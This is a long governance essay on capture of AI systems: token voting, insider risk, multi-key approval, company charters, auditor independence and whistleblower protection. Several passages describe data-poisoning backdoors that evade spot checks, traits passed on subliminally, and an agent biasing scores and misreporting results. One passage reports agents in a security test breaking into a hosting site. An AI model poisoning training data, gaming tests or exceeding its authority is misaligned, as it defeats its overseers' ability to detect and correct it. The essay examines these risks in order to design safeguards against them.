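The users of Steem, a blockchain for social media, responded to a takeover by leaving. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains*, a 2020 study, explains how Steem chose the people who ran it. Each user could vote for up to 30 "witnesses", and the 20 with the most support got regular seats. All of a user's coins counted toward each witness they chose, so a group with slightly more coins than its opponents could fill all 20 seats.

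In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of a competing blockchain called Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website. Steemit owned a large share of the coins and had indicated it wouldn't vote with them. The witnesses feared Sun would, so they changed the software to freeze those coins. On 2 March, three exchanges voted with coins their customers had deposited, and Sun's side replaced the top 20 witnesses.

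Less than three weeks later, his opponents launched Hive, a copy of Steem with the same history and mostly the same balances, but without Steemit's holdings. Many users and developers moved to it. Steem's new witnesses later confiscated coins from some of their opponents. Both sides had used control of the software to stop other people from using their coins, and each claimed to be defending the network.

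Hive could replace Steem for those who moved because its value came from the users and developers who adopted it, but a copy of the contract reviewer would still lack legal force. Some DAOs let a dissatisfied minority leave with its share of the treasury, as members of Nouns did in 2023. But Feichtinger and colleagues point out that this may not work when a DAO also controls something it can't divide, such as the terms of a lending service.

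### What Bittensor's votes control

Bittensor is the best-known attempt to organize AI development around a token. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that its token, TAO, had a total market value of about $3.4 billion in March 2026. The paper describes a network of 128 subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting protein shapes. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Each group receives 41% of a subnet's new tokens, and the subnet's owner, who writes the rules for the work, receives 18%.

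Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, the tokens committed to them. The software finds the stake-weighted median and reduces scores that are too far from it. Suppose a subnet trained the contract reviewer, and three validators with 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake scored a lenient finding at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted median would be 0.9, whereas an unweighted median would be 0.3. A builder who bought a majority of the stake could therefore reward leniency, much as a dishonest employer could by replacing human raters.

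Stake has been highly concentrated. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined all 64 subnets active up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together control a majority of the stake. Miners' rewards were more closely related to their stake than to validators' trust in their work.

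These figures warrant some caution because Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, and their data end just before Bittensor made a major change to its rules. Some large wallets may also pool tokens from many people.

Token holders have even less say over the software that runs the network. According to Blockworks, three Opentensor Foundation employees, whose names are not public, hold the keys, and any two of them can upgrade or pause the blockchain without a vote. Staking lets token holders influence which subnets receive new tokens but gives them no vote on upgrades.

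They used to have slightly more power. In December 2024, Bittensor's *Governance* page described a Senate of leading validators, which had to approve proposals by majority vote before one of the three key holders could carry them out. Bittensor has since removed that voting system from its software.

Taostats (2026) describes a draft of the planned replacement, in which 20 appointed people could submit proposals and two of three key holders would have to approve them within seven days. Leading subnet owners and validators would then review the proposals. TaoDaily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* describes an earlier version in which these reviewers could delay, cancel or speed up a proposal. In August 2026, Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* warned that the system was not yet in use and that the review would not constrain the key holders until the reviewing bodies had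 members.

Covenant AI, one of Bittensor's most prominent developers, left the network in a dispute over control. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor "decentralization theatre" and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising far more power than the public believed. Dare's team also complained that its subnets had stopped receiving new tokens. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation. TAO's price fell by about 18%, so token holders lost money whether or not the accusations were true.

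Covenant had trained a language model with 72 billion weights using computers across the internet. Outsiders could take part without advance approval, but token holders didn't get a vote on the training data, the specification or the finished model's behaviour. They influence training on Bittensor only indirectly, by helping decide which subnets get money. Subnet owners set the tasks, and validators score the results. Bittensor is therefore weak evidence about how well token votes would govern an AI model.

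### Votes that nobody can sell

Many DAO attacks worked because attackers could buy or borrow votes. Nobody could take over the Reviewer Board by buying tokens or taking out a flash loan, because its members can't transfer their seats. But members could still miss a meeting, approve an update they didn't understand or misuse an emergency procedure. Beanstalk's emergency procedure was dangerous because it let a temporary majority run new code. Under the Reviewer Board's fast procedure, four members can only restore a version that the administrative court has already tested, which limits the harm they can do.

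Giving each person one vote removes the advantage of wealth, but an attacker can then create fake voters. If 50,000 citizens usually vote on an update, 51,000 fake accounts can outvote them. The system would need to verify identities, and whoever did so could exclude opponents or approve fake accounts. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has both a Token House, which counts votes by token, and a Citizens' House, which counts them by person.

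Bribery is also possible when every citizen has one vote. A secret ballot makes it harder, because the briber can't check how a bribed person voted. Most DAOs show each vote immediately. One of the 48, Illuvium, keeps votes secret during voting but reveals them afterwards, so a briber can still check them before paying.

Parliament could instead choose a panel of citizens at random for each major update. If the builders had secretly gained the support of 20% of the people eligible for a 25-member panel, they would have a majority on only about one panel in 2,700. With the support of 40%, they would have a majority on about 15% of panels. By comparison, someone with 6% of a DAO's tokens can win a vote if holders of only 5% vote against them.

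Once the builders know who is on the panel, they could try to bribe its members. They would need 13 of them, and their annual gain of 20 million euros would cover about 1.5 million for each. Keeping the names secret and deciding within a few days would leave less time for bribery, but also less time for the members to learn about the update, so they would depend heavily on the person who explained the test results. If that person worked for the developer, the builders could try to influence the explanation instead of the panel.

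## Insider risk at AI developers

Someone inside an AI developer can alter an update before a citizens' panel sees it, which is a separate risk from a misleading briefing that can make the panel approve a bad update. An insider is a person or AI agent with authorized access to the systems that train, store or run a model. Human insiders include employees acting alone, company leaders and employees under pressure from a state. These groups have different powers and call for different safeguards.

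| Insider | How this person could alter the contract reviewer | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Employee acting alone | Add slanted examples to the training data or edit the code that scores findings | Colleagues who check each change |
| Company leader | Order staff to train toward a new specification or waive the usual checks | Staff who refuse, and approvers outside the company |
| Employee under pressure from a state | Make the same changes as a lone employee, with expert help | Approvers whom that state can't reach |

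Stealing a model requires only the ability to read its weights, while altering it requires the ability to change the weights or something that shapes them, such as the training data. Theft leaves the official reviewer unchanged, but a dishonest builder could run draft invoices through the stolen copy until one passed.

Leaders are especially hard to guard against because they may not have to break any rule. Forethought considers them the greatest risk for secret loyalties. In one of its scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management persuades the company that limits would hurt productivity. The system will therefore build a secret loyalty into the next model if a leader tells it to and no law forbids it. Such a system could also follow an order to make the contract reviewer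 more lenient, because leniency is not in itself a crime.

### Thefts and disputes over departing staff

Most of the court records concern theft. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports an allegation that an intern used Ding's Google identification card to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China.

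In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft.

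The material Ding took could help a competitor build a data centre and train its own models, but prosecutors did not accuse him of changing any of Google's. The case also shows how hard it is to prove whom an insider is working for. Prosecutors had Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme and his presentations to investors, and the judge still found the evidence of intent insufficient. If an engineer weakened the contract reviewer, prosecutors might be able to prove the change without establishing who had wanted it.

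Staff who move between developers raise a different problem, because they lawfully take much of what they know with them. xAI sued OpenAI over eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for good in June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of the eight, the engineer Xuechen Li, to reveal secrets about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. The ruling concerned OpenAI's responsibility, not Li's own conduct.

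Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* adds that Lin considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring. A construction company could therefore probably hire one of the contract reviewer's engineers and learn a good deal about what the reviewer tends to miss. The proposed ban on working for suppliers applies to the Reviewer Board's members, and the Public Contracts Act could extend it to the engineers who train the reviewer.

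### Recruitment and pressure by states

A state can offer an employee money or a career, threaten relatives who live within its reach, or use its laws to compel the employer. A case at OpenAI has drawn attention to recruitment. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security team found a small audio recorder behind a television in a conference room used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations, though they have not proved their account.

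Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report prosecutors' claims that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia and that the Saudi consulate offered to put up his full bond. His lawyers say that he has long-standing ties to the United States and that prosecutors have not charged him with acting as a foreign agent. A judge refused him bail in October, but Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reports that he was free by 25 November.

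OpenAI found no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors describe eavesdropping and a job offer, with no coercion or change to a model. But an engineer who did accept a foreign government's offer might have the access to change a model through their normal work.

Governments can also act through a developer's management. In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple then stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers. If the contract reviewer's developer were based in another country, that country's government might likewise order changes that favoured its own construction firms, and forbid the company to tell anyone. Every employee involved could be obeying the law. The finance ministry could reduce this risk by receiving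 the training data and code along with the weights, so that engineers in its own country could repeat the training.

### What is known about tampering

There is much less public evidence of insiders altering models. Apart from the changes to Grok's prompt that xAI blamed on employees, one reported case involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company sued a former doctoral intern surnamed Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). ByteDance alleged that Tian tampered with the code of an internal training project in June and July 2024 because of a grievance over how the company allocated resources.

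Social media posts described by Fortune (2024) put the damage at up to $10 million, but ByteDance said that the tampering had not affected its official projects. If ByteDance's accusation is true, an intern had enough access to disrupt a model's training. Making a model favour someone is harder, because an insider has to change its behaviour without spoiling its other work.

Few cases of tampering are known, but as with edits to chatbots, this is weak evidence that tampering is rare. Investigators can find a thief's copies of stolen files and show them to a jury, whereas a slanted example added to the training data looks like an ordinary mistake. A company that discovers such an example also has little reason to tell the public.

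Experiments suggest that tampering with a small amount of training data can give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* summarizes a joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 tampered documents could be enough. Larger models needed no more tampered documents than smaller ones, even though they trained on far more clean text.

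The trigger in that study only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a contract reviewer to excuse one builder's prices. But an employee could easily produce that many, and a spot check would probably miss them. If the training data contained a million documents and an inspector read 1,000 at random, the inspector would have a 78% chance of seeing none of the 250. The inspector would do better with a record of who added each document, because one employee's contributions are few enough to read in full.

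### What security standards cover

Developers' security standards also concentrate on theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribery, extortion and placing a recruit on the staff, and set out an influential scheme of five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. Level 5 should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. Nevo and colleagues thought Level 5 would take at least five years to achieve and require help from national security agencies.

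The report recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, cutting the number of people with access and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. These measures would also hinder anyone trying to fine-tune the contract reviewer in secret. They do less against an employee who edits training examples or the raters' guidelines, because the company's own training process then puts the change into the weights.

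Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. Its 2025 editions recommend higher levels for models that could accelerate or automate AI research, and present them as protection against weight theft. Anthropic promised in 2025 that ASL-3, its security standard for its more dangerous models, would protect weights from most attackers, including ordinary employees. In May of that year, it excluded two groups from this protection: insiders compromised by a state and "sophisticated insiders", a category that includes staff with lasting access to systems that process weights.

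The exclusion is candid, since it is hard to defend weights against people who need them for their jobs. But these people are also the best placed to retrain a protective AI. Anthropic rewrote the wider policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording shows what a leading developer was willing to promise then and may not describe its current controls. A parliament buying a contract reviewer should ask the developer which insiders its security standard excludes, and whether the standard covers unauthorized changes as well as theft.

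Outsiders have few ways to check such promises, and some of the most detailed evidence comes from journalists. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three of them said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, and that employees often modified these tools without security tests.

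OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. The complaint about the repository concerns read access, which does not let staff change the code. The untested changes to tools are more relevant to tampering, because an employee who can alter the software that tests a model may be able to hide problems in the model.

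Weak internal controls also help outsiders. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers used one of Anthropic's models in July 2026 to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some internal systems, including the shared repository. Someone who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access, so limiting what each employee can do protects against both dishonest staff and stolen passwords.

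### How many people should approve a change

Shared approval limits what a single insider can do. Suppose five people hold digital keys that can authorize a change to the contract reviewer, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt or under someone else's control. The 5% is invented because no public data give a real figure. If any one of them can authorize a change alone, the chance that at least one compromised person can do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

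If three of the five must sign, a corrupt change needs at least three corrupt key holders. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², because there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Adding the much smaller chances of four and five gives about 0.12%.

This calculation assumes that the five are corrupted independently. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that one employer or government puts irresistible pressure on all of them at once. The total becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared pressure. Adding more keys hardly helps:

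| Arrangement | Chance that a corrupt change can pass |
|---|---|
| Any one of five can approve | 22.6% |
| Three of five must approve, with no shared pressure | 0.12% |
| Three of five, with a 2% chance of pressure on everyone | 2.1% |
| Five of nine, with a 2% chance of pressure on everyone | 2.0% |
| Three of five, with the keys divided among three employers, each with a separate 2% chance of pressure on its own staff | 0.8% |

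In the last row, the developer and the Reviewer Board hold two keys each, and the administrative court holds one. Anyone who controls one employer still needs a key from another. This arrangement is safer than nine keys under one employer, even though there are now three employers to pressure. It would lose most of that advantage if the same government could threaten all three, so a country worried about its own ministers might give one key to a foreign audit office.

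Requiring all five signatures would cut the chance of a corrupt change further, to about one in three million if the key holders face no shared pressure. But any one key holder could then block a repair, and there is a 22.6% chance that at least one of them is corrupt. Under the three-of-five rule, it takes three key holders to block a repair or force through a change.

One engineer could mislead all five key holders, or a citizens' panel, with an inaccurate summary, so at least one key holder should have staff who rerun the training from the approved data and test the result. Protecting staff who report illegitimate orders would also help, because even a well-designed vote depends on someone telling the voters what happened before the update reached them.

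### When AI agents do the retraining

AI agents are taking over some of the work of training models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work. The estimate is Anthropic's own and relies on ratings made by its own models, so it is better evidence of a rapid increase than of an exact share.

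An agent that helps retrain the contract reviewer might choose old cases for the training data, write new examples, score the reviewer's draft findings, run the tests and summarize the results for the people who sign off on the update. Anyone who trains the agent or sets its instructions can influence all of these steps. If someone made the agent slightly more forgiving of large builders, it could give higher scores to findings that excused them, and the reviewer would learn to write more of those findings. The supervisors might see only a summary in which the same agent reported that the update had reduced false alarms.

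A trait may pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that did not fit a strict format, then trained a second model on the rest. After this training, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12%. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different starting models. An inspector might therefore read every training example and find nothing wrong, although the experiment tested simple traits rather than a complex loyalty.

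If the retrained model later trains its successor, the bias could persist after the person who introduced it has left, like the inherited secret loyalties that Forethought describes. Forethought recommends that research agents refuse requests to insert such loyalties or get around security, though a leader might first retrain the agents to comply.

AI agents can also exceed their authority without any person plotting it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the model-hosting website Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. An agent retraining the contract reviewer would also have a score to improve, and might do so by altering the test instead of the reviewer, although the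 agents in the July attack did not set out to change another model.

Because so many joined, copies of an agent should not be counted as separate approvers. Suppose copies of one model held three of the five keys, and the model had a 5% chance of being compromised. A compromise would give the attacker all three keys, so the chance of a corrupt change would be 5% instead of 0.12%. AI agents should be able to propose changes to the reviewer, but people in separate institutions should hold the keys.

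Agents do have some advantages over human insiders. They have no families that someone could threaten, and the developer can record everything they do and run the same task again. The Reviewer Board could have an agent from another developer repeat part of the work and investigate any differences in the results. That would take time, but procurement law changes slowly, so the contract reviewer could manage with two updates a year.

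## Company charters, audits and laws meant to prevent capture

With only two updates a year, the Reviewer Board could test each one thoroughly, but the developer's leaders would still decide what went into it. Those leaders might change, or investors might press them to win more government business. OpenAI and Anthropic have each placed a body with a public purpose above their management. How much protection such a body gives depends on who can replace its members and who can rewrite its governing documents.

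### OpenAI's foundation and the dispute of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it set up a business in 2019 to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control, with a duty to benefit humanity rather than investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

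No shareholder had the legal power to overrule the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman. But Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

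It isn't clear that the directors were right to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over product safety, and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. The directors had given staff very little explanation. Still, they had a legal right to dismiss him and couldn't make the dismissal last, because the company would have been worth little without its employees.

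In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge OpenAI's restructuring plan, and they obtained conditions before it went ahead. The company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the foundation can stop a model's release, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

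However, the two boards overlap. When the new structure took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The attorneys general are more independent because nobody at OpenAI can replace them, but they have many other duties and see only what the company shows them or a court makes it produce.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

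Anthropic gave a similar power to outsiders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who elect and remove a share of its directors. That share was to grow to a majority. The company's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so managers can't refuse to reappoint a trustee who opposes them.

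The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, itself and can only act through the directors it elects (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It fills four of the seven seats, but a single vacancy can cost it the majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reported in early October that one of the four seats was empty and that the chief executive could break ties. Amodei would therefore have decided any vote in which the three trust directors opposed the other three. The trustees could prevent this by filling the seat promptly.

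The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and wanted a way to correct it. Lawyers who worked on the design explain in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the required majority rises over time because the need for commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful. According to loops, the trust agreement was still secret in October 2026, so outsiders could not judge how hard an override would be.

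Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Going public usually gives outside investors more influence over a company. Anthropic limited that influence by dividing its stock into five classes, of which, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes, only one was for sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who gets which votes:

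| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
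| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The founders' Class F share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the filing and finds that the first left control with the trust and had no Class F share. The share has no expiry date, and if the founders can't agree, it votes in proportion to everyone else's shares. In September, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report that the founders would keep their 50.1% as long as three of them held a minimum number of shares. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the reported condition is in the final charter, two of three remaining founders could one day direct a majority of the general vote.

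In a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The structure makes a hostile takeover very difficult. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a buyer would still need time to replace them.

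The founders' position relative to the trust is more worrying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the people the trust supervises can overrule it. The trustees have no money at stake, while each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their financial motive to overrule the trust but does not remove it. Employees might side with the trust in a dispute over safety, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with its chief executive in 2023.

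None of these bodies has a duty to enforce another country's Public Contracts Act. A parliament that bought its contract reviewer from such a company could at least ask for a change-of-control clause. The clause would let the Reviewer Board keep the existing weights and end the contract without a penalty if the trust lost its powers or the founders sold their stakes.

### A safety policy that its author can rewrite

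Charters are hard to amend, but most of what AI companies promise about safety is in policies they can revise themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their dangers. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

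Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped would bind everyone, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

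The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it could have been made just as well in 2023. A promise to pause matters mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and those reasons are strongest when competitors are close behind. McCallum's objection to central bank contracts applies here too, because the company that had a motive to break the promise also had the power to rewrite it. Under the 2024 edition of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, which had no veto.

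Like xAI's guidance to its raters, the change falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Anthropic also announced and explained it, which let critics object but didn't give them a way to stop it.

In a new promise on the day of the stock market listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz, however, reads the filing as meaning that the company won't slow down on its own. A chief executive's statement is even easier to withdraw than a policy. If a developer promises never to make the contract reviewer more lenient without notice, parliament should put that promise in the contract and delay any weakening of it until the tenders already open have closed.

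### The Gujarat experiment

An outside auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises if the auditor has no reason to please the company. The best evidence on how to keep auditors independent comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and wastewater and report to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

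Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these rules for some plants. They took 473 plants and assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for two years, while the other 240 went on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
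- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the repeated measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors were inventing or adjusting them.

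Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

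This is stronger evidence than most of the research on captured institutions. Chance decided which plants got the new rules, so the rules are the likely cause of the difference between the two groups. But the researchers changed several things at once and could not say how much random assignment, central payment or rechecking would have achieved alone. The regulator could also order a plant to close, which gave owners a reason to care about an honest report.

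Rechecking supports the other changes by making false reports riskier for auditors. Suppose a plant offers an auditor a bribe of *b* for a false report, the regulator rechecks a share *r* of reports, and an auditor who is caught loses future work worth *D*. Lying doesn't pay if *rD* is greater than *b*. If the bribe is 30,000 rupees and the regulator rechecks one report in five, *D* must exceed 150,000 rupees to deter lying. When the plant chooses the auditor, an honest report can also lose the auditor future work, so the same rechecks deter less.

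The Reviewer Board could copy the arrangement for audits of the contract reviewer, drawing auditors by lot from a list of qualified firms, paying them from the levy and having another team repeat a fifth of the tests. Software tests are easier to repeat than smoke measurements, because the second team can run the same weights on the same contracts. Finding enough auditors would be harder. If only three firms could do the work and all three hoped to sell other services to the developer, a random draw would not make them independent.

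### Who chooses an AI company's auditor

In September 2026, Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see much more than outsiders who only question the finished model. But no law requires either company to admit them, so each could refuse an evaluator or later withdraw access.

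On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Because the companies signed in public, one that dismissed a critical auditor might be embarrassed, but it could quietly replace the auditor when the contract ended.

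California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 form create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would also bar auditors from examining companies in which they had a financial interest. They could not take a job with a company they had recently audited, which would make it harder to bribe them with the promise of a future salary.

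| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance, through the regulator | A central pool | The regulator |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise | No law settles this | The developer, by ending access |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Presumably the company |
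| SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from an approved list | Probably the developer | The developer can leave, and the attorney general can withdraw approval |
| AB 1405, 2025 version | Usually the audited company | Usually the audited company | Usually the audited company |

None of the AI arrangements in the table takes both the choice and the payment of auditors away from the company, as the Gujarat experiment did. SB 813 comes closest to an outside check on dismissal, because a certifier risks losing the state's approval as well as a customer. Illinois's SB 315 concerns compulsory audits, which would stop developers from going without an auditor. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and most of the false reports disappeared only after the plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors.

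Copying Gujarat's audit system too closely could cause problems. A randomly chosen auditor may know little about a developer's systems, and changing auditors often would expose its secrets to more people. A term of about three years would give auditors time to learn, as long as the company could not end the term early or decide whether to renew it.

### Protecting people who report tampering

An auditor who visits twice a year may never learn that someone altered the training data between visits, but an engineer on the team might. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report violations of the Act or catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The Act defines catastrophic dangers as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than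 $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

A lenient contract reviewer that cost taxpayers 25 million euros a year would be far below that threshold. General Californian law also protects employees who report illegal conduct, which would help if the tampering broke a law. It is harder to protect people who report legal but harmful changes, such as a new guideline that makes raters prefer the less disruptive finding. The Public Contracts Act could do so by protecting anyone who reports that the reviewer was changed without disclosure, even if the change was legal.

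The European Union's whistleblower directive would protect the contract reviewer better. It applies to public procurement and covers contractors as well as employees. An employer who punishes someone after a protected report must prove that the report wasn't the reason. But the directive might not protect an engineer outside the EU who worked for a foreign developer.

Companies can also use money to silence employees. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI apologized and released former employees from these terms. This is a reason for parliament to void such clauses in any contract connected with the reviewer.

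Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal may not be enough when they could take a large bribe instead. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people who report financial misconduct with 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. In the earlier example, a supplier could gain 5,000 by silencing the reviewer on fifty contracts. If the state recovered that sum, a 30% reward would be 1,500. A lone engineer might still prefer a bribe of up to 4,000, but if three engineers had to approve the change, the supplier could offer each at most 1,333, so each would gain more by reporting it. Rewards can also encourage false reports, so the state should pay only after a court has confirmed the tampering.

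### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* proposes that governments leave the technical work to licensed private regulators, which companies would have to hire. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and each regulator would decide how to achieve them. A bank regulator, for instance, might build software that samples transactions automatically. Jack Clark, who wrote the proposal with Gillian Hadfield, is one of the seven founders who direct Anthropic's Class F share, so he has a stake in how governments regulate the AI industry.

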